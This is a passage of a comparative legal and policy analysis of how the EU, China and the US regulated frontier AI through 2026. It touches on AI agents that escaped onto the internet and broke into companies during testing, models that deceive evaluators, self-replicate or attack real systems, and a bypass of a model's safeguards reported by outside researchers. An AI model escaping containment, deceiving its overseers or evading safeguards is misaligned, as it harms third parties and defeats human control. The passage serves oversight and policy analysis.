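The wording of the Act mostly supports Scannell. Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the agents' escapes onto the internet hardly count as such testing. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of a system "for its intended purpose", carried out to gather reliable data, and nobody intended these agents to break into other companies. Nor did the developers put the agents into service, which the Act also defines as supplying a system for its intended purpose.

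The Commission has better arguments elsewhere in the text. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and the recital on systemic risk covers "the entire lifecycle of the model". Those words would mean little if nothing that happens before release could count. A narrower case would avoid the exemption almost entirely. If a company already sells a model in the EU and missed the danger of escape in its risk assessment for that model, the failure concerns a product on the market, and the laboratory incident is only evidence of it. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans similarly told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies might reply that the July events happened before the Commission could fine them.

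By the official's theory, the Act covers an escape only when it affects the EU market. Whether a failure of containment would breach the Act would therefore depend on whether the victim had European customers, even if the developer was equally careless either way. If Scannell is right, the EU's duties on loss of control would not have covered either of the summer's two escapes, because both happened during testing.

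## China: enforceable rules about content

China's main AI rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, have been in force since 15 August 2023. They cover only services open to the public, so the EU's dispute over models in testing could hardly arise there. The Chinese authorities enforce their AI rules vigorously, and have closed apps, disciplined one of the country's largest technology companies and prosecuted the founder of a start-up. But nearly all of this enforcement concerns what AI services write, show or fail to label.

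### What a provider must do

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the seven government bodies that issued the measures. In AGORA's English text, Article 2 exempts research and in-house use. Selling access to a model through a programming interface counts as providing a service, so the rules still cover a developer when other firms build the app.

Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. Providers must also guard against discrimination and respect copyright, privacy and reputation.

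Article 9 makes these bans enforceable by holding providers responsible as producers of the content. A provider is therefore responsible for what its chatbot writes, roughly as a publisher would be, even though nobody at the company has read it beforehand. When a provider finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Providers must also report users who break the law.

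Article 17 also requires providers of services that could sway or mobilise the public to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. More than 1,200 services have now filed, so the category is evidently broad. Article 19 lets officials inspect a service and make its provider explain its training data and algorithms.

The penalties come mostly from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those statutes don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, criticise the company publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked.

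### What the government softened

The CAC published a draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 11 April 2023. It was harsher than the final text, which followed three months later.

| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development as well as public services | Public services only |
| Accuracy | Output "shall be true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy |
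| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services that could sway or mobilise the public |
| Banned output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Retraining, with no deadline |
| Users | Must give their real identity | No such clause |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no fine |

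Some of these changes made compliance possible. No language model in 2023 could produce only true statements, so every provider would have breached the draft's accuracy rule from the first day.

The removal of the fine matters little. The maximum was about $14,500, a negligible sum for a company like Alibaba, and fines remain available under the other statutes. The government also kept the power to order suspension, which is a much more serious threat.

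The draft's wider scope would not have helped much with catastrophic risk, even though a dangerous model can do harm before anybody releases it. The draft covered research in principle, but it required a security assessment only before a company offered a product to the public. It also named writing malicious software as a reason to cut off a user. The final measures refer only to "illegal activities", which presumably include it.

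### From socialist values to a pass mark

In February 2024, TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which defines what counts as a failure when a company tests its chatbot. It lists 31 risks in five groups: eight kinds of content that violate socialist values, nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services such as medical information.

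For incitement to subvert state power, the first risk on the list, the company collects at least 200 keywords and writes at least 50 test questions meant to draw out such content. It also writes at least 20 more questions that the model ought to refuse. Across all the risks, some of which require smaller numbers, it should have at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions. It samples from these keywords and questions and from its training data, and compares the results with fixed thresholds.

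| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of illegal or harmful content |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of all data | 98% free of it |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

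The company must check the answers in three ways, by human review, keyword matching and a classification model, and at least 90% of the answers must pass each check. A model can therefore pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contain something on the list.

The last test prevents a cautious company from passing by making its chatbot decline every question about politics. The questions the chatbot must answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, and it fails if it refuses more than 15 of 300.

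The committee gave priority to political and discrimination risks. It required 50 questions on each of these 17 risks, or 850 in total, and 20 on each of the other 14, or 280 in total. About three-quarters of the questions assigned to particular risks therefore concern politics or discrimination. The company may choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

### Which of these texts bind

The Interim Measures are binding. The committee drafted the February 2024 technical document with Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies that would have to take the test. The document gets its force from Article 17, which requires providers to submit an assessment when they file, and it tells them to follow its methods. It also serves as a reference for the regulator when judging safety.

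This arrangement resembles the EU's Code of Practice, which also spells out duties that a law created. A Chinese company may use different methods if it can prove that they work as well. If it fails some provisions, the finding under TC260's rules is that it has "partially met" the requirements, and the rules don't specify whether the CAC must then refuse the filing. Within the document, the pass rates are mandatory, while the figure of 2,000 questions is a recommendation.

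*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 90% threshold and again lists 31 risks. It also calls for regular checks for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Its GB/T prefix marks it as a recommended standard. CSET, which translated it, finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

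### Filings, delays and punishments

Enforcement began before the measures took effect. Xie and Zhao (2023) report in *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services* that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023. In its notice to developers, the store cited the earlier rules on deepfakes and said the apps lacked the necessary licences.

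The number of approved services has since grown quickly. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from a CAC report that Cui (2025) summarises, and the 2025 figure from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest figure comes from the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026).

| Date | Services with completed filings |
|---|---|
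| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| End of 2025 | 748 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 |

Another 955 apps and functions had registered with local regulators by October 2026, a lighter procedure for products that run on a model with a completed filing. (The 15 that S&P Global reported in early December 2023 were probably just the first batches.)

These totals count the companies that completed filing. The CAC's announcement gives no number for those that failed, gave up or are still waiting, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from it. The best figure on delay comes from Beijing, where officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). By then 216 models had completed filing in the city.

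The wait for individual products may be much longer. Apple introduced its Apple Intelligence features in the US in October 2024, but completed the Chinese filing for its tablets and laptops only in November 2026, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *133 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing* (2026). It is unclear how much of those two years the filing took.

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included platforms with weak content filters and companies that had not filed their models. By early July regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to Xinhua's *First Phase of the Campaign Against AI Misuse* (2026). They had also removed over six million pieces of content and nine open-source datasets. Huawei began checking whether AI services in its app store had completed their filing, so an app that has not done so may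 never reach most of its customers.

In the second phase, regulators dealt with about 2,400 more websites and apps. This can mean anything from an order to fix a filter to closure, and the published totals do not separate these. Sanctions for those that refused to change included warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure. The model cases in Xinhua's *Second Phase of the Campaign Against AI Misuse* (2026) clearly show what officials were looking for. They include absurd AI versions of classic novels, fake disaster scenes, celebrities' faces on dancing bodies, disturbing cartoons for children, and chatbots that produced pornography.

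Large companies also face enforcement. In April the CAC summoned the operators of three ByteDance products, the video editor CapCut and the AI platforms Catbox and Dreamina, over poor labelling of AI-generated content, according to Jiang's *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (2026). GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) lists the Interim Measures among the rules they broke. Regulators issued warnings, ordered corrections and penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

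Criminal courts have imposed the heaviest penalties. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, mentions the prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, over pornographic text that its AI had generated. Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026) lists a January 2026 appeal hearing, probably about the same app, as the first case of an AI provider sentenced over pornography. Neither the UK nor the EU has imposed anything comparable on an AI developer under the arrangements described so far.

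### Which risks the rules covered in 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* gives a snapshot of what governments were regulating by mid-2024. It analyzes eight government texts, five of them Chinese, and 16 company policies line by line. It identifies 314 specific risks and groups them into 45 broader categories.

The Chinese texts covered 23 of the 45 categories, and the Interim Measures alone covered 20. The EU also covered 23, but only with non-binding recitals included; the AI Act's mandatory requirements covered seven. The paper gives two figures for Biden's order, 16 and 20. Only Chinese rules included "disrupting social order" as a category, and only the Interim Measures mentioned damage to dignity, honour and reputation.

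One category that all three governments shared was "Autonomous Unsafe Operation of Systems". The Chinese wording behind it concerns content that may be wrong or unhelpful when generative AI is used in automatic control, medical information, counselling and critical infrastructure, a much milder concern than the loss of control that the category's name suggests. *AIR 2024* attributes this wording to the Interim Measures, but it comes from the February 2024 safety requirements. Despite the milder wording, this was one of only two categories that neither DeepSeek nor Baidu mentioned in its own policy, although the two companies' policies covered more than 90% of the categories in the measures.

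Because the study compared prohibited uses, it left out the documents in which developers set limits on biological or cyber capabilities. It also records whether a text mentions a risk, but not how many people the risk could kill. It therefore supports the view that Chinese rules were detailed and unusually concerned with social order, but it cannot show that they ignored catastrophe altogether.

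### Could content controls stop a dangerous model?

There is a strong case that China's rules are enforceable but not aimed at preventing catastrophe. The duties, the test questions and the published punishments all concern speech, social order and the protection of individuals. Article 2 exempts in-house models, which are the ones a developer might lose control of first.

In the general provisions of its February 2024 requirements, the official committee TC260 tells providers to be cautious about AI that may "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to focus on risks such as malware and biological or chemical weapons. This language about catastrophe is clearer than anything in the Interim Measures, and companies use the committee's text when they file.

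The committee did not turn the sentence into a test. The 31 risks include neither weapons nor self-replication, and the required assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, while the sentence is in chapter 4. A cautious company might classify instructions for a nerve agent as content that "endangers national security", but it could also pass the assessment without asking any questions on the subject.

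A better objection to the charge is that the regulatory system could serve other purposes. The CAC already knows who offers which model, demands test results and can suspend a service. Companies that build on another company's model should use one with a completed filing, so pressure on a single developer can affect many products. Adding 100 questions about pathogens to the test bank would not require a new law. Some reuse has already happened. According to Xinhua's account of the 2026 campaign, the developer MiniMax detected and blocked attempts to use its AI to write computer viruses and phishing software.

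How well this would work depends on the danger. Filters that detect political slogans can also detect requests for a toxin. But the required refusal rate of 95% is too low for weapon recipes, even if it is reasonable for insults. If each request for a recipe had an independent 5% chance of success, somebody who asked 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The committee's requirements also call for suspending users who enter illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day. This would slow such a person down, but an attacker with several accounts could still get through.

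The rules are much less suited to preventing loss of control. The tests examine a model's answers, and a model could answer 2,000 questions perfectly and still copy itself to another server when given the tools. The regulator also sees a model only when a company is ready to offer it, and the company may run the assessment itself. In September and October 2026, 133 services completed filing, more than two a day, which left the CAC little time to examine in depth what each model could do.

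Open models are another gap, because anyone who has one on their own computer can run it without the provider's keyword filter. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of downloads worldwide over the past year, ahead of American ones at 15.8%, according to figures in Phoenix's *China Fits AI With a "Safety Valve"* (2026).

### Loss of control in the newer texts

China's ambassador raised the danger of losing control of AI at the Security Council in 2023, and Chinese officials have since written much more about it. The fullest text is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which follows versions from 2024 and 2025. It makes "preventing loss of control" one of its five principles and warns that AI may improve itself beyond what humans can foresee and control. According to Zheng's *Preventing AI "Loss of Control"* (2026), it also covers models that seize resources without permission,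 bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators or break out of isolation. The framework therefore addresses advanced AI risks, but its stated purpose is to build consensus on good practice, so it is soft law.

The new binding rules cover other subjects. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that measures on AI services that imitate human companions, issued in April 2026 and in force since July, require safety management from a service's deployment to its closure. Chambers reports that such services need a security assessment once they reach a threshold such as one million registered users. Because the threshold depends on popularity, a companion app with a modest model could need an assessment even if a far more capable research model did not.

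In July 2026, the CAC released for comment a draft revision of the general regulation on internet services, which repeats the duty to assess services that can sway public opinion. CCTV News's *New Draft Measures Cover Online AI and Protection of Minors* (2026) adds that serious offenders could be banned from the industry. This would strengthen the sanctions but would not target them at catastrophic risks.

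Ethics review comes closer, because it can apply to a project before release. Trial rules that *AIR 2024* includes among its five Chinese texts require review for the development of highly autonomous decision systems in settings with risks to safety or health. By spring 2026 there were also trial measures specifically on ethics review for AI, reprinted in *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics. The 2023 rules define their category by where people use a system and how independently it makes decisions. That would cover some dangerous projects, but it does not depend on whether a general-purpose model could help build a weapon or escape from its developer.

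Hu Naying, who works on AI safety at the state research academy CAICT, has called for roughly the safeguards that the 2023 measures leave out. In October 2026, Hu wrote that the risk from AI was spreading from harmful content to unauthorised action (*A Warning on AI Overreach*, Xinhua, 2026). CAICT's own tests had found that some leading models attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu wrote that China still needed better methods for evaluating models during development, testing dangerous forms of autonomy and monitoring systems after release, and called for more independent testing of highly autonomous models before release.

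The details of filings are mostly confidential, so the CAC may already ask companies about such capabilities when they file. But a developer can find out little about its legal duties beyond those that concern content, labels and the number of its users. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that the government was speeding up work on an AI law, with safety standards for a model's whole life. Phoenix reports that the agency also wants developers and operators to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The agency offered companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under looser rules.

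## The United States: a reporting duty created by executive order

In October 2023, Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to tell the federal government what they were training, how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. No rule then in force in Britain or China addressed catastrophic risk as directly. But the duty only required companies to supply information, and a new president could revoke the order. Donald Trump did so less than 15 months after Biden issued it. China's planning agency now wants AI developers to make similar disclosures about risks and incidents.

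### Orders to officials and a demand on companies

An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials. It can bind companies only by using powers that Congress has already granted in a statute. The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14110 therefore consists mostly of tasks for agencies, several of which concern catastrophic risk.

| Who had to act | Task | Days allowed |
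|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Write guidelines for testing powerful models | 270 |
| Department of Energy | Build tools to check models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers | 270 |
| Department of Homeland Security | Assess how AI could help people make such weapons, and recommend rules | 180 |
| White House science office | Design a scheme for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 180 |
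| Department of Defense | Commission a study of AI and biological security | 120 |

None of these tasks required AI developers to do anything. NIST's guidelines were advice. The DNA scheme had more force, because agencies that fund biology research had to require their grantees to buy from suppliers that followed it, but this affected laboratories, not AI companies. Biden told Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" dangerous models, but he did not impose such rules himself.

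President Biden also told the Department of Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. These regulations would not bind any company until the department made them final.

The order's main demand on developers is in section 4.2(a), under which the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" companies to report. The order bases this on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity, a power Commerce had long used to survey industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors.

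### Which models the order covered

The duty applied to a "dual-use foundation model", which section 3(k) defines partly by how developers build it and partly by what it can do. The model must be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and be useful in many contexts. It must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

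- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

The third example is a little ambiguous, since it could describe a model that deceives its own developers or one that helps a person hide something from the authorities. The first reading is more natural, especially since another part of the order covers companies' tests for self-replication. On that reading, section 3(k) was one of the clearest references to loss of control in any government's rules at the time. It was also part of the definition that decided who had to report, whereas the EU's reference was in a recital, which creates no duties.

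A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against using its dangerous abilities. This is sensible because someone who steals the model's weights may be able to remove the safeguards. The rule also prevents a company from avoiding the reporting duty by training its model to refuse dangerous questions.

Defining a model by its abilities is difficult because nobody can be sure of them before training it. The order therefore covered "potential" dual-use models and required Commerce to set technical conditions for identifying them. Until Commerce did so, provisional thresholds based on computing power applied.

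### What companies had to report

Companies developing such a model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to report on an ongoing basis about three subjects:

| Subject | What the government would learn |
|---|---|
| Training | Current and planned work, and how the company protects it from sophisticated attackers |
| Weights | Who owns and holds them, and how the company guards them |
| Tests | How the model performed when testers tried to find flaws, and what the company did about the results |

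Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

The best feature of this duty is its early trigger, which let officials learn about a training run while the company was still planning it and covered models that developers never released. A duty triggered by training avoids both the gap in China's 2023 measures, which exempt in-house models, and the EU's continuing argument about whether its Act covers a model in testing.

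Its treatment of tests is weaker, because companies had a legal duty to report tests but not to run them. Until NIST had written its guidelines, companies had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no tests for self-replication had no results to report, and a developer that expected a bad result might even have preferred not to test. This gap may have made little difference to the leading companies, which had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would run such tests.

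Section 4.2 also did not allow Commerce to stop a training run, order a company to fix a model or delay its release. A company that reported its model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would have met its reporting duty and could still have released the model the next day. Under the Defense Production Act, officials must generally keep information secret if a company supplies it in confidence, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. The public and other developers would therefore not normally have learned of the result.

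The information would still have been useful. Officials could have warned hospitals about a new cyber threat, asked the company to wait, or gone to Congress with evidence, but each of these steps would have depended on someone else's cooperation. Wilfully refusing to answer such a survey carried a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for an AI company, though the prison term would presumably deter its executives.

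### The thresholds in numbers

For a typical language model, a common approximation of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of text on which the model trains. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Consider a model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters (400 billion) and 1.5 × 10¹³ training tokens (15 trillion). Its training takes

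6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | The example model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of high-impact capabilities | 10²⁵ | 3.6 times the threshold |
| Biden's order, general models | 10²⁶ | 36% of the threshold |
| Biden's order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | Not applicable to a text model |

The EU would therefore presume that this model has high-impact capabilities, but its developer would not have had to report it under the order's provisional threshold. The developer could reach 10²⁶ operations by increasing both parameters and tokens by two-thirds, to about 670 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens. This would nearly triple the compute, which depends on the product of the two.

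The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of genetic sequences would exceed it, using 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Biological models were much smaller than chatbots in 2023, so a single threshold would have missed the ones that worried biosecurity experts most.

The order's cluster threshold, 10²⁰ operations a second, corresponds to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 16-bit precision. Such a cluster could in theory train the example model in 100 hours. Real clusters spend much of their time moving data, so training might take two or three times as long.

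No model publicly known in October 2023 had used 10²⁶ operations, not even GPT-4. The threshold rested on the assumption that the next generation of models would need much more compute and that the dangerous ones would be among them. That assumption looks poor in hindsight. In December 2024, while the order was still in force, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled the best American chatbots on many tests. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 3% of the order's threshold, so an American company could have trained the same model without having to report it under that threshold.

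This criticism is partly unfair to Biden's officials, because the order told the Commerce Department to update the reporting conditions regularly. Commerce could have lowered the threshold or replaced it with a test of capability. The order is no longer in force, but South Korea uses the same threshold, as does California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI developers that took effect in January 2026.

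### From a survey to a proposed rule

On 29 January 2024, a day after Biden's deadline, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report information, especially safety test results. Commerce later described this as a pilot survey. It did not publish the answers, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies had anything to report or whether officials learned anything alarming.

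In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs American export controls, proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report every quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. Owners of large computing clusters would also have had to report quarterly. The rule would have replaced demands sent to chosen companies with a duty for everyone above a published threshold. Commerce had not finalized it when Biden left office.

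Critics, including Republican politicians and technology industry groups, denied that the Defense Production Act authorised the reporting duty. They argued that Congress wrote the Act to equip the country for war and other emergencies, and that a president could not use it to supervise a commercial technology used mostly for everyday tasks. Supporters replied that the Act plainly allows the government to gather information about industries that matter to defence, and that AI had become one of them.

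The supporters seem right about a single survey. Commerce had sent out similar ones for decades, and knowing who owns the largest computing clusters is relevant to national defence on almost any view. The critics have a better case against the proposed rule, since a permanent duty to report how a product performs in safety tests looks more like regulating the product than surveying an industry. The order tried to connect the two by describing its purpose as ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". That justification would be weak for a chatbot that the armed forces never use. No court had settled the question when the order was revoked.

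### How easily the duty ended

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump rescinded the order with Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The reporting duty had existed on paper for 448 days, and he did not need a vote in Congress, a period of public comment or a finding that it had failed to end it.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than six months after the US reporting duty ended, so the two were never in force at the same time. In early 2024, the US duty was in force while the EU's AI Act was still a bill. By late 2025, only the EU's duties applied.

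A final rule would have given the duty more protection, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before it repeals one. But that protection is limited, because an administration can decline to enforce a rule without repealing it. The Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which was a final regulation, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials can also refuse to apply a statute, but the next administration can still use it, and courts can sometimes order officials to act on it.

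### A voluntary review before release

Trump set out his own approach to frontier models in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He opens the order by praising his administration for removing constraints that Biden had placed on developers, then sets up a review of models before release.

In the review, the government first measures a model's cyber capabilities using a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether the model is advanced enough to be a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can choose those partners together with officials.

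This goes further than Biden's order in one respect, because officials can examine the model itself instead of reading the company's account of it. But participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The trigger also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens or deceiving its developers would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security, and warns of gaps if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

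### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed that order, his administration imposed a licence requirement on a model that was already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

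At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at such short notice, so it turned both models off for everybody. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

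Formally, then, Commerce did not ban the models. It required a licence before any foreign person could have access, and the practical result was a worldwide shutdown. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
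- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows Commerce to tell a particular company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of its goods reaching certain foreign military intelligence services.

Commerce has often used such "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that the government keeps these letters private and that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

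The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown explains that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the directive covered all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

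This is consistent with section 3(c) of Trump's June order, which only prevents people from reading the order's section on frontier models as authority for licensing. Another clause preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. A developer who took the order as a promise that the government would not require licences would still have had reason to feel misled.

The letter gave no details of the danger. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same things. As the company under restriction, Anthropic had a strong reason to minimise the problem, but Commerce published no evidence against which to check its account. According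 to Just Security, some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February.

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised to give the government expanded early access to future models.

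For 18 days, this was the heaviest restriction that any of the four governments is known to have placed on a frontier model because of its dangerous capabilities. It was binding and immediate, and it targeted an ability that could contribute to a catastrophe, but it imposed no duty on other developers. A company with an equally capable model could not learn from the letter what had made Fable 5 unacceptable or what would have made it safe. The episode is therefore strong evidence that the US government could compel a developer, but it does little to show that the government had a law on catastrophic risk.

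In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Those conditions would also protect the company from being caught by surprise again, as it was at the end of a Friday afternoon.

### Voluntary, after June

Commerce's letter made the voluntary review harder to refuse, because a competitor of OpenAI had just lost its best product without having refused any request. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed.

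A White House official told Semafor that officials finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting that month agreed to the framework, but that the administration did not intend to publish it. Outsiders therefore did not know the thresholds, the models covered or the trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly calls it voluntary in name only.

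That description reasonably captures the pressure on developers, but a developer that skips the review breaks no law, and the government would have to find some other power to punish it. The export-control power it used in June might not survive a court challenge. Under the definition of a binding obligation, the review is soft law, though it has much more force behind it than the promises of July 2023.

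In September the administration added an accord with industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which calls the accord "nonbinding". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for standards on control and for reviews by their boards. Outside auditors would address a weakness in Biden's order, which relied on whatever tests the companies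 chose to run. But a company that misses the deadline for hiring them will not have broken the law.

### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

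| Proposal | Main sponsor or sponsors | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published its outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before it releases one, so it would cover in-house models, which Biden's order also covered but most other rules do not. It would also hold developers liable when their models take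 unintended actions against third parties. The government could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require people to oversee the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

Biden's reporting duty began to apply to companies after three months. Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost at once. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again. Even if the next Congress passed the draft in its first month, most of its duties would not apply until the summer of 2028.

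## What governments had said and required before 2023

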